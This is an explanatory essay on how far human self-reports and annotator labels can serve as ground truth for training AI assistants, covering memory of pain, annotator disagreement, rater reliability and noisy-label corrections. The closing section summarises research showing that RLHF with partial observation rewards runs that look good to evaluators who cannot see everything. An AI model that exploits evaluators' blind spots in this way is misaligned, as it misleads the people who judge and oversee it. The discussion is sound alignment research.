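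Nisbett and Wilson think the shocks had become less painful to these people, who were unable to report the change. But the shocks may have hurt just as much, and the people may have coped better. The skin response can't settle this, because it isn't pain itself, and researchers learn how it relates to pain partly by asking people about their pain. The experiment shows that a report and a bodily measure can disagree, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

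### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

At four o'clock the woman only has to notice how her head feels. If the assistant asks at bedtime how bad the day was, she has to remember how she felt, and the premise that her report matches her experience is much harder to defend.

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish several things that economists have called utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

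Experienced utility can be measured at two times. *Instant utility* is how a moment feels while it lasts. *Remembered utility* is the person's later judgement of the whole episode. Kahneman and colleagues then define *total utility*, which nobody reports directly, as a sum over the moments. If someone rates her pain once a minute, the total for n minutes is simply

total pain = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where p₁ is her rating in the first minute, and so on. With continuous ratings, it is the area under the curve.

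Later judgements don't work like this sum. In a 1996 study by Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Afterwards they rated the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely (the standard deviation was 13 minutes), yet the correlation between a procedure's length and its overall rating was only 0.03. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the overall rating much better, with a correlation of 0.67. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, and the disregard for length *duration neglect*. Kahneman and colleagues report the same pattern for short film clips, where a two-minute view of an amputation left much the same impression as a 45-second one.

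To see what this could do to an assistant, suppose it guides the woman through a painful neck stretch for tension headaches. The useful part takes three minutes, and the assistant can either stop there or have her hold a milder position for another two minutes that do her no good. Her pain ratings might look like this:

| | Ratings, minute by minute | Total | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
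| Short stretch | 6, 8, 7 | 21 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Long stretch | 6, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 27 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The long stretch contains all the pain of the short one and six points more. But if she follows the peak-end rule, she will remember it as milder, and an assistant trained on her bedtime ratings will learn to add the useless minutes. Asking her to rate the pain every minute solves the problem only if the assistant sums the ratings. If it averages them, it will still add the useless minutes, because they lower the average.

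Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The extra time was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they had.

| | Ordinary ending | Extended ending |
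|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |

Patients given the extended ending remembered less pain, but only by half a point. The trial doesn't show that they suffered more in total. Average pain and length were unrelated, so multiplying the two gives a reasonable estimate of total pain, about 99 for the ordinary ending and 97 for the extended one. The claim that people preferred more pain rests on the trial's design, which added some discomfort and took none away.

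The trial also gives a more favorable picture of memory than the peak-end rule does. Average pain was the best single predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes. Length again predicted almost nothing (0.10). Most of the patients had taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but length was no better a predictor among those who had no anaesthetic. So the patients' memories reflected how intense the pain had been but not how long it lasted.

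Memories of a change may be less accurate than memories of an episode. In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote an essay against their own opinion, and many moved towards the view they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same opinion then. A user who changes her mind about an assistant's advice might likewise report that she had always held her new view. For pain, the remedy is to record the patient's rating each time, such as a 7 at two o'clock and a 3 at four, and never to ask her how much the pain has improved.

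### Which of the two an assistant should serve

Silver and Sutton's proposal uses both kinds of report. A pain score typed at four o'clock is close to instant utility, while the occasional satisfaction rating that adjusts the weights in the reward depends heavily on memory. If the woman remembers a long stretch of pain as milder than a short one, her satisfaction rating could teach the assistant to discount the more accurate minute-by-minute scores.

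Kahneman himself came to doubt that moments should have priority. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) quotes a 2018 interview with *Haaretz* in which Kahneman says that people don't really want to be happy from moment to moment, but "want to be satisfied with their life." He had come to think that the story people tell about their lives matters much more to them. Mitrouchev takes this as a reason to consider building the theory on remembered utility instead.

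He also questions two assumptions behind the sum: that moments can be added up separately, regardless of what came before or after them, and that a minute of pain counts the same whenever it happens. A reinforcement-learning system with a discount factor below 1 breaks the second assumption, because it gives less weight to next month's pain than to today's. Its developers may have chosen that factor to make training run smoothly, without meaning to take a position on anyone's welfare.

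Remembered utility has practical effects too. Redelmeier and colleagues wanted patients to come back, since repeat examinations can catch cancer early. Of the patients who remembered the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the mildest. The effect of the extended ending itself was less certain. Of the patients who had it, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be chance, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings. Still, a doctor could reasonably add a minute of mild discomfort for a better chance of seeing the patient again.

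These points don't make memory the right target for a headache assistant. The man with amnesia has no bad memories of his toaster, so an assistant that served only remembered utility would let it shock him every morning. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people who consider the question directly all agree that it matters how long pain lasts. Someone who leaves out duration when she looks back has therefore probably overlooked it rather than decided that it is unimportant.

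Kahneman's later view is a separate matter from the colonoscopy ratings. A person may care more about being satisfied with her life than about her pain in a given minute, and then her satisfaction is the target and her statement of it is good evidence. But the patients were asked about total discomfort, and an answer to that question is wrong if it ignores duration. So a sensible default for an assistant is to reduce pain as she feels it, and to treat a bad memory as a further harm with its own effects. If she would accept a longer stretch of pain in exchange for a milder memory, she can say so once the assistant has explained the tradeoff. The patients in the trial couldn't make that choice, because the design required that nobody tell them which ending they were getting.

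### Whether one person's 3 is another's

The last premise concerns the numbers people give when they rate their experience. Kahneman and colleagues argue that pain is no harder to measure than loudness or warmth, which are also private experiences. When researchers vary the strength of a shock or the sweetness of a drink, people's ratings rise in an orderly way, and the curve has a similar shape for different people. The scale also has a natural zero, which matters when researchers add ratings up. If the scale started at 1, every painless minute would add a point to the total.

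What people mean by zero may still change over time. Mitrouchev gives the example of someone who grows rich, gets used to caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as much as she once did. Kahneman and colleagues would say that different things now feel neutral to her, while neutral itself feels the same. That may be right about the feeling, but developers see only the number she types. After ten years of daily headaches, a person might type 0 on a day she would once have rated 2.

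The colonoscopy research offers some direct evidence that people share a scale. For 53 patients, an observer, rather than the patient, estimated the discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patient's later rating, about the same as the 0.67 for patients who had estimated their own discomfort. This would be surprising if everyone used the numbers in a private way. It also weakens the claim that no observer has access to someone's pain, at least when the pain is visible. Pain such as a headache is easier to hide. And we know the observers did well only because the patients also gave ratings.

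A correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained (0.71² is roughly 0.5). Some of that variation could easily come from stoical patients typing 4 where others would type 7.

Surveys often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers then compare the averages of two groups. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which group is happier on average. The answers rank people by happiness but don't measure how far apart they are, and the average depends on those distances.

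The same thing can happen with pain scores. Suppose the users of one assistant have a pain of 2 on half their days and 8 on the other half, while the users of another have 5.5 every day. The averages are 5 and 5.5, so the first assistant looks better. But if the badness of pain grows with the square of the score, so that an 8 is 16 times as bad as a 2, the averages are 34 and 30.25, and the second assistant looks better. The result reverses even though the answers and their order stay the same. Broad categories add another problem, because "moderate" could cover people near the top of the range in one group and near the bottom in the other.

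Comparing a person only with herself doesn't remove the difficulty, because the two rows could equally be the woman's own scores for January and February. But if in February she has fewer days at 3 or worse, fewer at 5 or worse, and so on for every score, then February was better however the points on the scale are spaced. This still assumes that she uses the numbers the same way in both months.

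Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald gave a well-known reply in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. A single number for how someone felt predicted their later behaviour better than a set of economic and social facts about them. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the likelihood rose at a fairly steady rate.

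That is strong evidence against the view that the numbers are meaningless. It is also some reason to treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal, but only if the likelihood of leaving rises steadily with the feeling itself, which is hard to check. It doesn't really answer Bond and Lang's objection to comparisons between groups. Even if the French and the Danes used the scale quite differently, unhappy workers in both countries would still quit more often than happy ones.

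Asking people the same question twice tests how consistent their answers are. Alan Krueger and David Schkade, in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures* (2008), interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for a measure of feelings during the day. If nothing had changed in those two weeks, around 60% of the variation in the answers would reflect lasting differences between the women. But a woman who always rates herself two points too high will do so both times, which makes the scale look more reliable. Conversely, a headache changes by the hour, so a low correlation between Monday's score and Thursday's would not show that the measure is bad.

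### Reports for which the argument works

The argument is strongest when a person reports a noticeable sensation while she is having it, to a system meant to change that sensation. She might be answering "How much does your head hurt now?" or, while still eating, "Do you like this cake?" Developers can safely use her answers to tell whether her afternoon was better than her morning. They need further assumptions to average a month of answers, and still more to decide which of two users deserves help first.

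A user's report of tiredness after exercise can also serve as ground truth, as long as tiredness is the target. Whether the exercise is making the user fitter should be measured instead, for example by timing their performance.

The argument extends beyond sensations to a person's plans and what she was paying attention to, which Nisbett and Wilson include among the things she knows better than an observer does. If an assistant books a flight for the ninth and the user says she meant the eighth, she is the best authority on what she meant. She may have typed the ninth, and the assistant may have followed its instructions perfectly, but neither fact counts against her report.

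A report of lasting satisfaction can also serve as ground truth if the developers are trying to improve satisfaction and don't treat the report as a measure of total past pain. The argument gives much weaker support for relying on a user's opinion of the assistant's answers, which may change each time she is asked. She knows that she liked an answer, but she is no better placed than anyone else to know whether it was right.

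## Disagreement and random error

When developers ask several people whether an answer was right, those people often disagree. Developers usually record the majority label or the average rating, hoping that individual mistakes cancel out. Whether these mistakes cancel out depends on why people disagree.

Survey researchers have long handled disagreement between answers with a measurement model, which treats each answer as a true value plus an error. Suppose a woman watched three hours of television a day last week. She is surveyed twice about that week, and she says two hours a day the first time and four the second. Both answers are about the same week, so the difference comes from errors of recall or attention.

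### Where a label comes from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt this model to the people who label data for AI systems. An annotator might have to mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. If j stands for the claim, i for the annotator and t for the occasion, then

label_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where

- μ_j is the true value for the claim.
- β_j is the claim's difficulty. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it open whether the bird or the cage talks, so even careful annotators can get it wrong.
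- ρ_i is the annotator's own tendency. Someone without medical training might mark a correct claim about vitamin D as false every time she sees it.
- σ_ijt is momentary error. A tired annotator might mark it false that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, although she knows better.

Labels like "true" and "false" can't be added up, so Chew and colleagues add the terms into a score and convert it into the probability of a correct label, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator with a score of 4 is right about 98% of the time, with a score of 2 about 88%, and with a score of 0 only 50%. A claim hard enough to lower the score by two points therefore only slightly reduces a strong annotator's accuracy, but leaves a weaker one guessing.

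The equation shows which errors averaging can remove. Asking one annotator many times averages out her momentary errors but leaves her tendency. Asking many annotators also averages out their tendencies, provided these lean in different directions. Neither removes β_j, because it is the same for everyone who sees the claim. Nor can we use the labels to separate β_j from μ_j, because if a claim misleads everyone in the same way, the labels look exactly as they would if the truth were different.

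Pain reports fit the original survey version better, because the true value is one person's pain at one moment. Asking repeatedly can average out that person's random errors but not their habits in using the scale, and no second person can report the same pain to reveal those habits.

### One truth or one for each person

So far the model assumes one true label per item. But two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, stick to their answers for years, and neither be making a mistake. Chew and colleagues allow for this by giving each annotator a truth of her own:

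μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here δ_ij is how far annotator i's considered view of item j is from the shared view. In this version, she makes an error only when her label differs from her own considered view.

Developers need to know which version fits their task, because they should try to remove disagreement under the first and preserve it under the second. Chew and colleagues propose a test in which annotators judge each other's labels. The log-odds that a judge accepts a label are

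α + labeller + judge + item + pair

where α sets the overall rate of acceptance. The pair term measures how much more readily this judge accepts this labeller's work than their separate tendencies would predict. With a single shared truth, the item term should vary far more than the others, since some items confuse everybody. With individual truths, the labeller and pair terms should vary far more than the item term, since people with a similar outlook will accept each other's labels.

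The test used VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators decided whether the first statement in each pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance |
|---|---|
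| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

These figures don't meet the standard Chew and colleagues set for their conclusion that individual truths describe the task better. The item variance is nearly four times the labeller and pair variances combined. The largest differences are between judges, and a strict judge can agree with a lenient one about the right label while demanding a better explanation. There were also only four judges, which is very few for estimating how much judges vary.

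Their other evidence is that the odds of annotators rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items. This seems to show people standing by their own readings, but some of the link comes from how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so someone who stands by an unusual label helps make the item ambiguous. VariErr also can't show how often annotators would change their answers, because nobody labelled the same item afresh, and the study's two "trials" are two ways of scoring a single label.

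Even a large pair term wouldn't be conclusive. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

### Four reasons people disagree

Suppose five people rate how helpful a chatbot's reply to a grieving man was, and their scores range from 2 to 9 out of 10. One of them may have made an error, such as misreading the reply. They may have different values, with one caring most about honesty and another about comfort. They may also have interpreted the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

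Finally, some of the five may have *no settled opinion*, but the form requires a number. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many of them apparently had no opinion to report. Others have relevant feelings but form an answer on the spot, which depends on what they have just noticed. For example, more people choose the same operation when the doctor describes it as having a 90% survival rate than when the doctor describes it as having a 10% death rate.

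| Reason for disagreement | What happens if the same person answers again | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Her answers scatter around one value | Average more answers |
| Different values | She gives much the same answer | Keep the answers separate, or decide whose values count |
| Different readings | She gives much the same answer | Rewrite the question |
| No settled opinion | Her answer changes, often with the wording | Let her say "don't know" |

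Asking the same question again therefore can't show whether annotators disagree because they have different values or because they interpreted the question differently. Developers have to find out what annotators took the question to mean, for example by interviewing a few of them. If developers decide whose values count, they are giving annotators authority in Coyne's sense.

An answer made up on the spot can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a system can reasonably learn from it. Averaging answers from people with no opinion gives an equally precise number, but it doesn't measure a preference.

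### Checking whether people agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to an AI would be. They searched for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

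Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases of this kind to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view.

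These proportions deserve little weight. The classification relied partly on subject matter, so a large difference on a trivial greeting was almost certain to count as having no preference. All 44 cases also had large differences to begin with, so we can't use them to estimate how common empty answers are among ratings in general.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of requests that its researchers considered equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request about the same controls. This gap may reflect more than wording, because the first request mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output, which the annotator may have taken for an engineering question. With only three pairs,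 a few doubtful equivalences could change the percentage a lot.

The researchers then split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

So developers can't assume that inconsistent annotators give the same ratings as everyone else on average, just with more noise. But some of the 18.6% may be due to chance, because dropping any large group of annotators will flip some close votes. The link between consistency and harm ratings may also be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not she is paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering out inconsistent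 annotators would improve a reward model.

In their data, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the difference in people's consistency. Developers therefore cannot easily use these traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance, and have to repeat some questions to find out who is consistent.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement among experts with similar training. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

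The researchers measured *reliability*, which here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Under a common guideline, reliability below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent.

| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
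| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 |

The two columns are related by a standard formula. If one rater has reliability R, the average of n raters has

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

With R = 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, as in the table, and the average of nine similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.77, which would count as excellent. A second panel of nine would produce much the same averages, even if the members of both panels disagreed about what they were supposed to be rating.

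This seems to have happened with boundaries, which covered how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 96% of the replies that a colleague gave a 4. She said in an interview that she gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested seeing a professional and didn't claim to be therapy.

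This disagreement seems to come at least partly from the two psychiatrists reading the same heading differently, though Jafari and colleagues treat it as a conflict of values that averaging can't settle. If the form had asked whether the reply stated that it came from an AI, both psychiatrists would probably have given the same answer nearly every time. They might still have disagreed about whether a good reply needs that statement, but developers would have known what they disagreed about.

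Despite the low reliability, the psychiatrists' ratings typically lay only about half a point from the average of the three. Reliability falls when the replies are similar in quality, because less of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between them. The measure also counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. One psychiatrist averaged 4.19 and another 3.64, but if both rate every reply, a constant difference between them can't change how the replies rank. It does distort a comparison between two companies' systems if the stricter psychiatrist rates one system and the more lenient psychiatrist rates the other.

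Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was high on suicide. Ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Developers therefore learn less from each rating of replies involving suicide or hallucinations than from each rating of other replies.

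### When noise does little harm

Random error is sometimes only an expense. Suppose one piece of headache advice works 70% of the time and another works 60% of the time. Users report yes or no, and 20% of the reports flip at random because people tap the wrong button. If the true success rate is p, a yes comes either from a success that didn't flip or from a failure that did:

reported rate = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

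The true rates of 0.70 and 0.60 appear as 0.62 and 0.56. The better advice still has the higher rate, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about 1,050 reports on each piece of advice, three times the roughly 350 they would need without the flips.

The order stays the same at any flip rate below one half, as long as the rate is the same for both pieces of advice. (If people flip more often after one of them, the error is systematic and can reverse the order.) Developers who know the flip rate can also recover the original figure, since (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.70.

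The same goes for pain scores. If the errors in a user's scores average to zero whatever advice she gets, they leave the average reward for each piece of advice unchanged. A reinforcement-learning system that looks for the highest average reward will have the same best policy as it would without the errors, but will take longer to find it.

Flips do more damage to comparisons. With 20% of picks flipped, an answer that leads by two points wins about 73% of them instead of 88%, so a reward model will score it only about one point ahead. However large the true lead, the measured lead can't exceed about 1.4 points, because the recorded share of picks never exceeds 80%. The ranking is still right, but the scores are closer together. In RLHF, if the gaps between scores shrink and the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, the system will change less than the developers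 intended.

### Errors that people share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from person to person. If each person's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two people have correlation r, the average of n reports has an error with variance

s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays the same. If s is 2 points and r is only 0.1, the variance with 100 reporters is 4 × (0.1 + 0.009) = 0.436, so the standard deviation is 0.66 points.

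| Number of reporters | Error of the average if r = 0 | Error of the average if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

With that small correlation, the average of 100 reporters is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones, and adding more reporters can never make it more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. A developer who ignored the correlation would believe the average was accurate to 0.20 points, when its error was actually more than three times as large.

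Item difficulty, the β_j in Chew and colleagues' model, is one source of shared error. If a chatbot's false answer about tax law sounds plausible, it will sound plausible to most annotators. Annotators may also have read the same misleading instructions or looked up the answer on the same website. Shared errors are hard to notice because they make annotators agree. Even developers who know the true answers will find it hard to detect a correlation of 0.1 between annotators' errors, since 100 pairs of errors will often show a correlation that size by chance.

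Recruiting different kinds of people or having them use different sources can reduce r. Once r accounts for most of the remaining error, either change helps more than recruiting more people of the same kind.

The formula also applies to one person's repeated reports. If half the variance in a user's errors comes from a lasting habit, r is 0.5. If s is 2 points, averaging even a thousand answers will leave an error of about 1.4 points.

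### Picking the best of many

Noise also misleads developers who test many options and keep the one with the best reports. Suppose an assistant tries 100 headache routines. Their true benefits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reports on each routine have a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the reports then comes from real differences between routines, so the reliability is 0.5.

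The routine with the best reports will look about 3.5 points better than average. Its true lead will be only about 1.8 points, because it came first partly by being good and partly by having lucky errors. With normal distributions the rule is simple:

expected true lead = reliability × reported lead

Trying more routines increases both the real benefit and the exaggeration. The best of 10,000 would look about 5.4 points better than average but would really be about 2.7 points better, so the real benefit and the overstatement would each rise from about 1.8 points to 2.7. The error in each routine's reports is completely random, but it becomes an error in one direction when developers look only at the routine that scored best.

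They can correct for it by collecting fresh reports on the winner, which will on average show its true lead. They can also collect more reports before choosing. Collecting four times as many on each routine raises reliability to 0.8 and the expected true lead of the best of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

The halving depends on the normal distributions. If most reports are accurate but a few users make huge slips, the top routine may be the one with the biggest slip and no better than average. A similar problem arises on a larger scale when a system is trained against a reward model, because it searches through a vast number of possible answers, and some score well only because of noise in the annotators' choices.

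### Asking again and asking more people

Repeating a question is the most direct way to measure momentary error. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which requires far fewer questions than asking everything twice. But a person asked about her headache again after five minutes may remember her first answer and repeat it, which hides the error. If developers wait until she has forgotten, the headache will probably have changed. Repetition works better for questions about a fixed piece of text, such as whether a chatbot's reply is offensive.

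When several people can report on the same thing, developers have to choose between having more people rate each item and having more items rated. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated this choice using real ratings of social media comments, chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably a comparison of two AI models would reach the same result.

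Researchers found that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on what developers want to measure. They should usually add items to measure how often a system matches the majority label, but they need more raters per item to measure whether it matches the range of opinion. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

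These results are about whether a second study would agree with the first. If the raters in both studies share a misunderstanding, the second study will repeat the first one's mistake, however many raters it has.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each person is without knowing any of the right answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the most influential models in the field.

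The method estimates a table of probabilities for each annotator, called a confusion matrix, which shows how often she gives each possible label for each true label. An annotator who calls too many things harmful will have a different table from one who answers at random. A computer starts with rough guesses at the right answers, such as the majority labels, and fills in the tables as though these were correct. It then uses the tables to make better guesses, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

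Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, on yes/no questions where both answers are equally likely. Ana answers yes, and the other two answer no. The majority says no, but the odds in favour of yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so yes is the right answer with probability 80%.

We can work out people's accuracies just from how often they agree. Two people answering a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong. If Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently, Ana would agree with each of the others 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and Ben and Carl would agree with each other 52% of the time. Those accuracies are the only ones that fit these agreement rates, provided that all three people do better than chance and each is as accurate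 when the right answer is yes as when it is no.

The method depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. If Carl starts copying Ben, they agree 100% of the time, and each still agrees with Ana 58% of the time. The method would then estimate that Ben and Carl are 100% accurate and Ana is 58% accurate, so it would give almost no weight to Ana, even though she is the good annotator and they are the poor ones. Annotators who rely on the same bad website could cause a milder version of this error.

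Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each question has one right answer. If people disagree because of their values, the method tends to treat the minority as inaccurate. It also can't help with the headache reports, because nobody else can rate the same pain.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to comparisons of chatbot answers. They estimated each annotator's accuracy and the most likely true preference for each comparison, then dropped the comparisons estimated to be ties. In a dataset with 227 annotators, their method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% with simple voting. In training, they gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed.

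They tested the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate of a small Llama model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate of a small Qwen model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although most of their other tests showed gains. The simpler approach of dropping the comparisons that annotators had said they were least sure about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half of the gain.

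A second dataset did not record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. They still found improvements. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding contested comparisons, which does not require knowing which raters are reliable.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Another approach is to leave the labels alone and change how the system learns from them. If developers know that a proportion c of the picks are flipped, they can replace the usual loss, which is the penalty for predicting a pick badly, with

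((1 − c) × loss for the recorded pick − c × loss for the opposite pick) / (1 − 2c)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss the system would have had with no flips. With c = 0.2, the corrected loss is 4/3 of the first loss minus 1/3 of the second. The correction removes the distortion but makes training noisier, and it works only if c is known and is the same for every comparison.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted a method that needs no such figure. In ordinary DPO, the recorded picks to which the model gives the lowest probability affect it most. If the model gives a pick a probability of p, the pick's effect is proportional to 1 − p, so a pick with a probability of 1% has 99% of the maximum effect. That is sensible if the pick is right, but a flipped label on an easy comparison will also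 get a very low probability.

Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the pull by p raised to a chosen power. If the power is 1, the pick with a probability of 1% now pulls at about 0.01 of full strength. They prove that a flipped label's influence shrinks to zero as the label becomes more implausible, and that this isn't true of ordinary DPO or the four variants they examined. The trained model can also flag labels that are probably wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues report that removing the flagged labels from a widely used Anthropic dataset improved the results of several training methods.

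The proof assumes that a correctly trained model would give flipped labels a very low probability. That is reasonable when one answer is clearly better. But when opinion is truly split 60 to 40, the less popular pick is still plausible, so flipped labels look much like honest ones. The method can also discard correct labels because they look implausible. For example, if a model has learned that headaches come from stress, training may largely ignore a label that correctly favours changing a desk lamp.

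## Systematic error

Suppose an assistant can install software in two ways. Action A works 70% of the time, and users always report correctly whether it worked. Action B works only 60% of the time, but in 30% of its failures no error message appears and the user reports a success. B's reported success rate is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72

so B looks better than A although it is worse. Collecting more reports makes things worse. With 100 reports on each action, developers would choose B roughly 60% of the time. With 1,000 they would choose it about 84% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

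This error is systematic, so averaging more reports does not remove it. It changes a decision when it favours the worse option by more than the true gap between the two. If users overlooked 20% of B's failures instead of 30%, B's reported rate would be 0.68, below A's. B's reported rate exceeds A's only when users overlook more than 25% of B's failures.

An error that affects every option equally doesn't change their ranking. If the woman with headaches enters every pain score two points too low, her assistant can still learn which advice leaves her in less pain. Similarly, if users overlook 30% of the installation failures for both actions, the reported success rates are 0.79 and 0.72, and the better action still ranks first.

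A constant error can still do harm when developers compare reports with a fixed threshold. If an assistant recommends seeing a doctor only for pain of 7 or more, a user who types 6 when her pain is an 8 won't get the recommendation.

### When the reporter sees only part of what happened

The users in the example honestly reported what they saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) formally analyzes what RLHF does in this situation. Researchers had already noticed people misjudging the movements of a simulated robot hand, but later work builds on this paper's analysis.

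In their model, a person compares two runs of a system without seeing everything the system did. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to pick the run with the higher expected value, following the Bradley–Terry rule. Standard RLHF treats her picks as though she had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each run looks to her:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

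Suppose that no policy (way for the system to behave) both looks best to her and is truly the best. RLHF then selects a policy with a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best one. By the equation, she must on average overestimate the selected policy more than the truly best one, or underestimate it less.

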